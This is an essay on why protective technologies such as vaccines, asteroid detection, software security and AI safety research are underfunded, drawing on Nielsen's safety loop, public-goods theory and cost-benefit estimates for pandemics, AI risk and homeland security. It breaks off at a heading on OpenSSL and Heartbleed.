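# Why protective technologies are underfunded

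## What protective technologies are, and when societies supply them well

A protective technology is one whose main value is preventing, detecting or limiting harm. Examples include vaccines, seat belts, smoke alarms, telescopes that look for asteroids heading towards Earth, and software that keeps intruders out of a hospital's computers. The harm may come from nature, as with asteroids and most infectious diseases, or from other technologies, as with car crashes and hacking. The word "main" matters because nearly every useful technology prevents some harm. Refrigerators, for example, prevent a good deal of food poisoning, but they don't count as protective technologies because people would want them anyway.

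Societies supply some protective technologies well. Modern airliners, for example, are very safe, and the companies that build and fly them pay for much of that safety themselves. Other protective technologies appear underfunded, meaning that an extra dollar spent on them would bring society clearly more than a dollar of benefit. Common examples are vaccines against diseases that have not begun to spread and research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Any explanation of why these are neglected also has to fit the successful cases. People clearly care about safety in air travel, so a general indifference to safety cannot be the explanation.

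### Three kinds of protection

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides risk-reducing technologies into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A defensive technology shields people from a danger without changing its source, as a vaccine or a firewall does. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself so that it does less damage, as a system that automatically shuts down an overheating reactor does. A substitute technology does the same job as a risky technology with less risk, as a wind farm does when it replaces a coal plant.

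Sandbrink and colleagues' model case is low-emission energy. The sooner cheap solar panels reach a growing country, the less coal it burns before it switches. From this they draw a general strategy, differential technology development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The strategy requires people to predict early what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find only that both are "sometimes viable", and they present the strategy as one lens for regulators and funders to use alongside broader oversight of innovation. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the strategy and kept the three kinds.

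Different kinds of protective technology tend to have different sources of funding. A substitute such as low-carbon power has ordinary customers, since people want electricity whatever they think about the climate. A safety feature is sold as part of a product that people already want. A defensive technology often needs a separate buyer, and whoever creates the danger seldom pays for it.

### How the idea developed

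The name of the strategy goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple its future. Bostrom argues that if a technology promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it, and that no ban can be fully enforced in a world of many independent states. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could end humanity if it released tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and therefore their order. So Bostrom proposes slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological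 weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom also complains that scholars have neglected existential risk, and suggests more money for mapping asteroids near Earth.

The pessimism about bans looks excessive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out that door locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. If so, a technology's commercial promise depends partly on public sentiment, and funding is easier to redirect than Bostrom allowed.

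Bostrom also described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good. A public good is something whose benefits cannot be withheld from anyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. If astronomers find an asteroid in time for engineers to deflect it, people survive whether or not they helped pay for the telescope. This encourages free riding, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

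In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a political form, which he called "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited the proposal with combining ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restated the core aim as building technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without giving more power to central authorities. He argues that the two parts of this aim support each other, because where attack is easy, either people face a constant risk of catastrophe or someone poses as their protector and keeps power over them permanently.

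The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that accelerating beneficial technologies would be a fine plan if there were fifty years to spare, but that very powerful AI might be only a few years away, so somebody would also have to slow dangerous technologies. He answered with two proposals. One is legal liability for harm from AI. The other, for use if liability proves too weak, is a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin began with only the accelerating half of Bostrom's original definition, and these proposals add the slowing half.

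Decentralization also rules out many ordinary business models for people who build protective technology, so Buterin has worked on new ways to pay for public goods. Funders can support such work in two basic ways. Push funding pays for research in advance, usually through a grant. Pull funding promises payment for a result, such as through a prize or a commitment to buy.

In his notes of January 2024, Nielsen asked how the strategy depends on institutions. In 2019 he had asked people on Twitter what they were personally doing about climate change, and roughly 150 replied. A surprising number did nothing directly beyond voting, and several defended this by saying that the causes were systemic, so flying less would treat only a symptom. Nielsen did not fully agree, but he took the point about causes and applied it to protective work in general. He asked which kinds of protective work fit today's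 markets, research bodies, charities and governments. He also asked which important kinds lack adequate support from present institutions and values, why they lack it, and what would have to change. The question of why important work lacks support bears most directly on underfunding, and it leaves open whether the causes lie in the institutions or in what people value.

### The safety loop

Nielsen begins with cases where protection arrives without anyone planning it, which he attributes to a process he calls the safety loop. In rough outline, a company sells a product that injures some of its users, visibly and soon after they start using it. Other customers hear about the injuries, connect them with the product and stop buying it, or voters press the government for rules. The maker loses money, and its rivals see that the same could happen to them. They pay engineers to remove the danger,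 and the safer product takes over the market. The loop repeats when another fault comes to light. Companies that have watched others go through it also test their products before the first sale, and in trades such as food and toys, regulators often give some help.

The main example in Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. As he tells it, three Comets crashed in the first year and the aircraft never recovered commercially, while other manufacturers paid close attention and learned to build much safer jets. (His two essays differ on what became of the Comet. In January he has it lingering for a while, in December he has the maker discontinuing it.)

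The loop worked here because plane crashes are hard to overlook and kill the customers themselves, within hours of boarding. Each crash can also be traced to one model from one manufacturer, so rivals could win sales by building safer planes. But the market was only partly responsible. Knowledge of why a plane broke up is close to a pure public good, and here the state supplied it. British government scientists found that metal fatigue had caused the Comet's failures, and a public inquiry made the findings available to every competitor.

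The loop varies in strength even between similar industries. Nielsen notes that problems on Boeing aircraft get extensive coverage even when nobody dies, whereas car makers face almost no scrutiny despite selling a much more dangerous product. Many car companies long opposed seat-belt laws. One plausible reason for the difference is that car deaths happen a few at a time and drivers, unlike airline passengers, can blame each other.

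Learning from accidents also requires that enough people survive to apply the lessons. The deaths of early Comet passengers led to changes that made flying safer for later ones. Bostrom had already listed "the futility of the trial-and-error approach" among the features that distinguish existential risks from other risks.

Refrigerators show that this loop can work as it should and still help create a larger, less visible danger than the one it removes. Early models used ammonia as the coolant, which sometimes leaked and killed people. As with the Comet, customers could see the danger and manufacturers fixed it promptly, in this case by switching to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). But CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Refrigerator owners could not see this happening, and Nielsen writes that it took decades to understand.

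Governments dealt with the second danger through the Vienna Convention and then the Montreal Protocol, which required a worldwide move away from CFCs, largely to hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. These were the first treaties that every member of the United Nations ratified. Nielsen gives some of the credit to Du Pont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, which might have been expected to oppose the change. The company had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to become a major seller of HFCs, so after some hesitation it backed the change, and other manufacturers followed. Nielsen wonders whether the treaties would have done so well if Du Pont had strongly opposed them. Nobody can know, but this is a reason to be careful about citing the ozone layer as proof that treaties solve such problems, since few polluters have a profitable replacement ready. HFCs also created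 a new problem, because although they don't damage the ozone layer, they are powerful greenhouse gases.

Researchers who study risk call this a risk–risk tradeoff. *The low‐carbon risk society* (2024) illustrates twelve such tradeoffs for each of three technologies that people adopt partly to reduce harm: solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficiency retrofits. It sorts them by whether the new risk is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The move from ammonia to CFCs changed both, replacing a danger of poisoning in the kitchen with a danger of radiation for everyone.

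### Where the loop breaks

Nielsen lists conditions under which markets supply safety badly, each of which breaks the loop at a different point: the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear, is spread thinly over many people, or is hard to see and measure.

When a product harms third parties, the people who suffer are not the people who pay for it. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The buyer of a CFC refrigerator got a safer kitchen and the seller got the money, but the damage fell on people who were not part of the sale and so had no purchase to withhold. If the harm is delayed, as when an illness appears thirty years after exposure, the managers who chose the material have retired, and the product may have left the market before anyone thinks of avoiding it. When harm is spread thinly, the total can be enormous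 while no single victim loses enough to sue, campaign or even notice. Nobody owns the ozone layer or a stable climate, so nobody can charge for damage to them. Nielsen lists this problem with property rights as a separate condition.

Even when everyone agrees that a harm exists, it can be hard to measure. The standard economic remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the damage, which requires a figure for the damage. Nielsen gives rough figures for the social cost of a tonne of carbon emissions under three successive US administrations: about 50 dollars under Obama, less than 10 under Trump and more than 200 under Biden. Politics might explain the low figure, but there is still a fourfold gap between Obama and Biden, who belong to the same party. Carbon is also one of the easier cases, because the emissions themselves can be measured.

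Nielsen does not treat all of these failures as externalities, and his examples support him. Added sugar harms almost no one but the person who eats it, yet the loop still works poorly because the damage builds up over years and no single meal causes it. Asbestos harmed many people who worked with it or lived near it, and there too the delay was a large part of the problem. The distinction matters for policy because a tax on harm to outsiders does not help a buyer who cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Better labels could help that buyer but would not protect outsiders.

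People can sometimes close a broken loop by other means. Nielsen's examples are the ozone treaties, the US Clean Air Act and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues from these that people respond better when they collectively expect a worse threat. Shared expectation prompts them to act, as crashes did for jet aircraft. This mechanism is weaker because expectations are easier to dispute than crashes, and companies with something to lose can pay to prolong the dispute. Still, it has worked well enough that a blanket claim that societies neglect protection would be wrong. Nielsen even suggests that part of the slowdown in economic growth since about 1970 may reflect new institutions that trade some growth for safety, though economists have other explanations.

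The dangers discussed so far come from products that somebody sells. Many protective technologies guard against other dangers, such as asteroids and viruses that cross from bats to people. The safety loop doesn't work for these because there is no seller to put pressure on. The economic problem is also reversed, because the benefit of protection, rather than the harm from a product, spills over to outsiders. Whoever pays for the protection therefore collects only a small part of its value. Similarly, Nielsen expects markets to provide too little collective safety to the extent that it resembles a public good, though he grants that the resemblance is imperfect.

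### Disputes over what counts as protective

All of this assumes that one can recognize a protective technology. Often one can, but even the first list of candidates included some that are now disputed. Besides vaccines and sensors, Bostrom recommended surveillance and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because both could help reduce other risks. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later anyway, and that developing it early could help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people now would count work on superintelligence as risk reduction, though he has come to find it plausible that such systems will be essential for protection. He expects that surveillance will, by default, increase risk.

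Missile shields are the classic example of a technology that sounds defensive but whose protective value is disputed. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a system to shoot down long-range missiles before they reached the United States. At the time, each side held back from a nuclear attack because the other could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. A shield too leaky to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an opponent had left after being hit first, so its owner would have less to fear from striking first. Knowing this, the opponent may build more missiles or act rashly in a crisis. Nielsen reports that many analysts concluded for such reasons that the shield would make war more likely. Whether they were right depends on how well the shield works, on military doctrine and on what each side believes about the other, so it can't be judged by looking at the hardware alone.

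People are similarly divided over geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Some regard it as protection against global warming. According to Nielsen, Bostrom used it in 2019 as an example of what not to develop, at least in forms that would let one individual drastically change the climate. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon, which a large part of humanity depends on for food. Much of the disagreement is about control, since spraying by an international body raises different concerns from spraying by a single impatient government.

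Biodefence can also create risks, because it trains people and produces materials that can be used in an attack. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, killing five people. In 2008 the FBI said it believed the sender was an anthrax expert in the US Army's biodefence programme. Nielsen thinks the case raises the question of whether such programmes do more harm than good, but he does not conclude that they do, since they may have prevented worse attacks.

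Most protective technologies may be easier to classify than these. Nielsen thinks it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology is protective, and he names aircraft safety engineering and flame-retardant building materials as clear examples. Asbestos, however, was a flame-retardant building material, and builders valued it for decades for that reason, though it causes cancer. The category can still be useful, but this example suggests that "reasonably clear" should mean clear after some years of use.

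A lack of money therefore does not by itself prove neglect. A legislature that refuses to pay for a missile shield may have understood the problem better than the engineers who proposed it, and the same may be true of some geoengineering projects. To say that a protective technology is underfunded is to claim both that it would reduce harm on balance and that more money would reduce harm enough to be worth the cost. Both claims need evidence. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent assessors from diverse backgrounds and more historical study of which technologies surprised people. He worries that donors who now fund protective technologies could create more problems than they solve. Asteroid telescopes, secure software and most vaccines fairly clearly reduce harm on balance, so good judgement about side effects is not a convincing explanation for a shortage of money in those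 cases.

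## How to tell that a technology is underfunded

A technology is underfunded if spending another dollar on it would bring more than a dollar of benefit. Suppose a city faces a 2 percent chance this year of a flood that would do $500 million of damage. Renting a set of pumps for $1 million would cut the chance to 1 percent and reduce the expected damage by $5 million, so the city should rent them. A second set would also cost $1 million but would only cut the chance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, reducing the expected damage by $500,000. The city should therefore stop at one set, even though a serious risk of flooding remains.

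A small budget can therefore be the right one even for a technology that clearly reduces harm. Only a few projects may be worth paying for, and the best may already be funded. Returns also tend to fall as spending rises, as they do with the pumps. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modeled this mathematically for computer security in 2002. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports their result that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the loss an organization expects and is often far less. Under those assumptions, a company that expects to lose $1 million a year to hackers should never spend more than about $370,000 to stop them.

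A field can have more projects than people able to do them. If only fifty scientists in the world can do a certain kind of work and all of them are busy, doubling the grants may mostly raise their salaries. Such a shortage makes it harder to tell whether the field is underfunded, because it may itself result from years of low funding that gave students little reason to enter. In that case, spending more on training might achieve little this year but a great deal over ten years.

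To show that a technology is underfunded, you need to estimate the harm it is meant to reduce, how much a particular programme would reduce that harm, and how much the programme would cost.

### A worked example: global catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary cost-benefit methods of US government agencies to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They take their main risk figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent. That leaves a 17 percent risk of catastrophe per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly.

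A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people kills at least five in nine. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, and the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade is 1.85 percent, each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one (5/9 × 1.85 percent, less a small allowance for those who will die of something else first). That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

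The calculation may overstate the risk from nuclear war because it treats every full-scale nuclear war as killing 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sun. Some scientists doubt that the effect would be so severe, and Shulman considers it less likely than the cited research does. Ord's figure for pandemics may be too low for this calculation, since it covers only those that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects and leaves out some that would kill 5 billion. Spreading the AI risk evenly over a century also looks doubtful given how fast AI has advanced. If most of that risk falls in the next decade or two, the figure for this decade is too low.

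Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme. It includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures against accidental nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion and expect the programme to reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support the second figure with a thought experiment in which they imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours and ask whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find this plausible, and it may be, but they are relying on judgement rather than measurement.

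Lives can be converted into dollars using the value of a statistical life, the amount a government counts as the benefit of avoiding one expected death. It is based on what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to avoid one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range that starts at about $7 million.

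Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives, worth $1.27 trillion at the low figure. Agencies discount future benefits by a yearly rate, since benefits may come late. Shulman and Thornley use the highest standard rate, 7 percent, and assume that all the benefit comes after ten years and all the cost is paid today. This roughly halves the benefit, to $646 billion, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent. The calculation includes only American lives, and about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument does not depend on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

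They consider these assumptions deliberately cautious. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 points. With that figure, the main value of a statistical life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

### The same sum with a tenth of the risk

Suppose Ord's figures are ten times too high, so that the risk this decade is 0.185 percent. It makes sense to assume that the programme would still remove the same share of the risk, so its benefit would also fall tenfold. If it still cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would remove more than half of it, which nobody should expect.

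| Assumptions | Benefit per dollar at the original risk | Benefit per dollar at a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cut of 0.1 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| Cut of 0.5 points, $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $8.10 | $0.81 |
| Cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $20 | $2 |

(The cuts are those at the original risk. In the right-hand column they are a tenth as large.)

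The cautious version passes with some room to spare at the original risk but fails badly at a tenth of it. The version that Shulman and Thornley consider most realistic still passes at a tenth of the risk, by two to one. Whether the whole programme is worth funding therefore depends more on the risk estimate than their phrase "comfortably pass" suggests.

Testing the whole programme at once may be a mistake, though. Its listed costs add up to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics. Work on AI safety and governance accounts for up to $10 billion, although AI contributes more than half of the estimated risk. On the cautious values, $10 billion pays for itself if it reduces the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. That reduction is only about 1.5 percent of the AI risk, even if the AI risk is a tenth of Ord's figure. The cheap parts of the programme can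 pass the test at risk levels where the whole programme fails, so a government applying the test should price each part separately.

The pandemic measures are the expensive part, at about $30 billion a year, but they can be justified without guessing about unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1 percent a year. Preventing one in five of them would lower the risk to 0.8 percent and save an expected $32 billion a year, so the measures would roughly break even without doing anything about worse pandemics.

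### Pandemic losses and vaccine factories

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, use a much longer record, of 476 epidemics since 1600, to estimate how often large epidemics occur relative to small ones. They use the most recent twenty years to estimate how often epidemics of any size now occur. By these estimates, a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 occurs about once in 105 years. They add up the value of lives lost (at $1.3 million each, a world average), lost economic output and lost schooling. The expected loss is $712 billion a year, or $17.8 trillion in present value, and deaths account for 73 percent of it.

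The annual figure is an average over many quiet years and a few terrible ones, and it depends heavily on assumptions about the rarest pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues assume that no pandemic can be worse than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. Without that ceiling, the expected loss roughly doubles, to about $1.5 trillion a year. Halving the probability of a pandemic halves the original estimate, to $356 billion, while lowering the discount rate from 4 to 2 percent raises it to $2.1 trillion.

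A loss of $712 billion a year would not by itself show that anything is underfunded, since there might be no good way to prevent it. The economists therefore test a particular programme, in which governments would spend $60 billion up front on vaccine factories and supplies and $5 billion a year to maintain them. This would be enough to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. They compare the programme with waiting for the pandemic and then building as fast as possible. Building early would complete the vaccinations about seven months sooner. Counting only the next serious pandemic, it would bring $539 billion in extra benefits for $35 billion in extra costs, a net gain of $504 billion. The costs are low partly because the economists assume that renting the factories to vaccine makers between pandemics would recover 70 percent of the yearly cost.

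The economists also vary the size of the programme, which comes closest to measuring the return on an additional dollar. Spending $30 billion up front yields a net gain of $303 billion, $60 billion yields $504 billion, and $113 billion yields $705 billion. The net gain per dollar falls from about $10 for the first $30 billion to nearly $7 for the next $30 billion and a little under $4 for the last $53 billion. In the model, returns are still well above zero at the largest size tested, but the economists warn that a much larger programme could run into rising construction costs and political limits that the model leaves out.

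Other forecasts suggest the danger could be larger. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues report a 2023 forecast by Nita Madhav and others that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, with a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at least once every fifty years. The $712 billion estimate implies only about 240,000 deaths a year. Careful teams' estimates of pandemic deaths can therefore differ about tenfold, even with centuries of records.

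### How much to spend on AI risk

For AI there are no such records, and the calculations rest on assumptions about both the danger and the remedy. The best known comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks what share of income a purely selfish person would give up to lower the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

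s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here "effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and "value of life" is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. Jones first uses numbers meant as lower bounds, with an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a life worth $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 0.01 and 180 gives 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 percent of national income.

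The full model produces much larger estimates. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Unlimited spending could cut that risk by half, and spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would cut it by a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values for the main inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent of them it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending could do little to reduce it.

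The cases where the right amount to spend is zero matter as much as the average. In this model, spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar is. The main case assumes a risk of 1 percent, which is a guess. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar then yields about three dollars of benefit, and the right amount to spend is about a sixth of the economy. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead, the first dollar yields only about 30 cents, and the right amount is zero.

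Gilson (2026) reports that Jones, in an interview, translated 1 percent of US GDP into more than $310 billion a year and said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The second statement is easier to defend, because the model has no limit on how fast a small research field can grow, and it is hard to see who would do $310 billion worth of useful safety research next year. A much smaller increase needs much weaker assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarizes a 2025 paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who also find that large spending on safety is justified. They go further than Jones in finding that, in some cases, a person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI at all.

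*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model, which looks at computing power instead of money. In the model, an AI company must divide its chips among developing stronger models, safety research and serving customers. In the starting case, safety gets 5 percent of the chips, and AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top human experts in 18 months. When a regulator shifts chips from customers to safety, mostly early on, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on the starting risk assumed.

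These are large gains for a modest price, but Gan makes clear that they come from an assumed scenario. The model assumes a rate at which safety research lowers the danger, and nobody has measured that rate. The same is true of Jones's "effectiveness". For vaccine factories, by contrast, the economists could get costs from industry experts and production times from the experience of COVID-19.

### Can anyone know the probabilities?

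The most obvious objection to all this is that the probabilities are guesses, and the amount of disagreement among informed people suggests that the objection is serious. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks and were rewarded partly for accuracy. About half were specialists and half were "superforecasters" with a good record on short-term questions. After the debates, the typical specialist gave a 10.25 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, while the typical superforecaster gave 4 percent.

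The gap between the specialists and the superforecasters is wider for worse outcomes. Clancy calculates from their answers how much each group expected advanced biotechnology to add to yearly risks. The specialists' figure is about 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and about 140 times for human extinction. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. So the tenfold reduction tried above is not extreme, and for extinction it is well within the range of current disagreement.

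A government that spends nothing on a danger is also guessing, because it acts as though either the risk or the effect of spending were close to zero. A more useful response to an uncertain risk is to calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for the programme to break even. People can then argue about whether the risk is above or below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on the risk itself.

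Another objection is that the money might do more good elsewhere. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an "OOM" is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten) points out that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, whereas Jones values an American life at $10 million. This is a good reason for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible to consider those charities first, but it does not show that protection is adequately funded. The $10 million reflects what Americans would pay to reduce their own risks, so they gain from a programme that costs them less than that per life saved. Several things can be underfunded at once, and a technology that passes the test is not necessarily the one to fund first.

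### Protection that fails the test

Governments also spend too much on some kinds of protection. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) counted $690 billion in added US spending on domestic security in the decade after the September 11 attacks. They counted another $417 billion in indirect costs, such as passengers' time in airport queues and extra road deaths among people who drove to avoid the queues.

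Nobody knows how many attacks the added measures prevented, so Mueller and Stewart calculated how many the measures would have to prevent to justify their cost. With assumptions chosen to favour the spending, the answer was 1,667 a year, or more than four a day, if each attack would otherwise have succeeded and done $100 million of damage. For attacks costing $1 billion, it was 167 a year, or nearly one every two days.

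The spending would also break even if it prevented one $5 trillion attack every thirty years, and a nuclear bomb in a large city might do damage on that scale. Mueller and Stewart reply that officials cite such scenarios to justify the spending but direct most of it at much smaller threats, such as bombs set off by lone amateurs. If that is right, the nuclear scenario supports spending on securing and detecting nuclear materials but does little to justify the rest of the budget.

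They also report that when the Department of Homeland Security chose what to protect, it often scored a target's vulnerability and importance on a scale of 80 points and the likelihood of an attack on a scale of 20, then added the two. Analysts normally multiply likelihood by damage to calculate risk. When the scores are added, an important building that nobody will ever attack can still get up to 80 points and the money that goes with them. A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 2010 that, except for natural disasters, the department had no methods of risk analysis adequate to support its decisions.

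The Cato Institute (2022), a think tank that favours smaller government, judged that the problem had continued. A handbook chapter, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Measures to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2026), likewise concludes that in most countries domestic terrorism is too small a hazard to justify the effort spent on it. But the danger can change, so a budget that was far too large in 2011 is not necessarily too large now. Bloomberg Opinion's *Terrorism May Get an Unwelcome Boost From Budget Cuts* (2026) argues that the conflict with Iran has raised the risk of attacks in the United States just as the government has cut counterterrorism resources.

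Of the cases examined here, the evidence of underfunding is strongest for vaccine factories. Glennerster and colleagues found that the probability of a pandemic would have to be 20 times lower than they estimate for their programme to stop being worthwhile. Even if the lives saved were given no value, the savings in output and schooling would cover the cost. The claim is more conditional for AI. Someone who accepts a risk of around 1 percent, and thinks research can reduce it at all, has good reason to want more spent on safety, but the models cannot provide a reliable estimate of how much more.

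## Protection that everyone shares and nobody can charge for

A vaccine factory can return several dollars for each dollar spent and still attract no investor, because most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing. Similarly, suppose 1,000 firms use the same free software, and a $1 million security audit would save each firm $25,000 in expected losses by finding the worst flaws. The audit is worth $25 million in total, but a firm that bought it alone would pay $1 million for a benefit of $25,000, so no single firm will buy it.

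If the firms split the bill at $1,000 each, every firm would come out $24,000 ahead, but each would do slightly better by letting the other 999 pay. The auditor can't solve this by charging for the results, because once the programmers publish a repaired version, anyone can download it. If they gave the repairs only to paying customers, everyone else would stay exposed, and attackers who got both versions could compare them to find the flaws.

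Firms sometimes try a pledge that binds only if enough of them sign. If all 1,000 must sign before any of them pays, a firm that refuses loses the audit, so refusing no longer makes sense. But then one stubborn or inattentive firm can block the deal. If the organizers require only 900 signatures, at about $1,111 each, every firm again hopes to be among the 100 that stay out.

The outcome also depends on how unequal the firms are. If one of them is a bank that would itself save $1.5 million, it will buy the audit and the other 999 will benefit for free. The bank would not buy a second $1 million audit that saved it $300,000 and saved the others $5 million, so there would still be too little auditing.

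### Whose effort counts

Some shared protection works differently from the audit. Jack Hirshleifer's economics paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) classified public goods by how individual contributions combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the classification to computer systems and illustrates it with city walls. In the total-effort case, a wall's strength depends on the combined work of all the builders. In the weakest-link case, protection depends on the wall's lowest point, because attackers will climb over there. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

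When protection depends on everyone's total effort, people stop contributing too early. In Varian's model, each member pays c per unit of effort and gains v if the system keeps working. Each extra unit raises the chance that it does by P′, which shrinks as total effort grows. A member acting alone stops when v × P′ = c, whereas a planner who counted the gains of all n members would continue until n × v × P′ = c. With 1,000 identical firms, spending is worthwhile for the group until the last dollar saves each firm only a tenth of a cent, but a firm that counts only its own savings stops once another dollar would save it less than a dollar. If another thousand firms start using the system, the ideal amount of effort rises but the actual amount doesn't change. When members differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes all the effort.

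Free riding is a smaller problem when protection depends on the weakest link. If each town on a river maintains its own stretch of dyke, and a breach anywhere floods them all, a town that neglects its stretch is flooded too. Varian finds that identical members of a group can reach the ideal level of protection without outside help. They can also get stuck below it, because nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour. When the towns differ, the one that gains least for its money determines how well all of them are protected. Paying for a poor town's dyke is often the most useful thing a rich town can do.

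With a best-shot good, only the best effort counts, so one contributor can supply everybody and a second adds nothing. Usually, either somebody has enough at stake to pay the whole cost, or everyone waits. Hirshleifer concluded that shortages are milder than usual for weakest-link goods and worse than usual for best-shot goods. The conclusion about best-shot goods depends on the details of the model. In Varian's simpler model, they are no more undersupplied than total-effort goods, because a single member does all the work in both cases.

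In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested the ranking in laboratory games. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed it, with the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. They note that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. So although firms will be strongly tempted not to buy the audit, some will buy it.

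Software combines these types. One good audit can serve every user, which makes auditing close to a best-shot good. But a typical website runs on many free components, and an attacker may need a hole in only one of them, so the security of the whole depends on its weakest part. The comforting prediction about weakest links doesn't apply here, because the volunteer who maintains a neglected component loses much less than the banks and hospitals that use it, whereas a town that neglects its dyke gets flooded.

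### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

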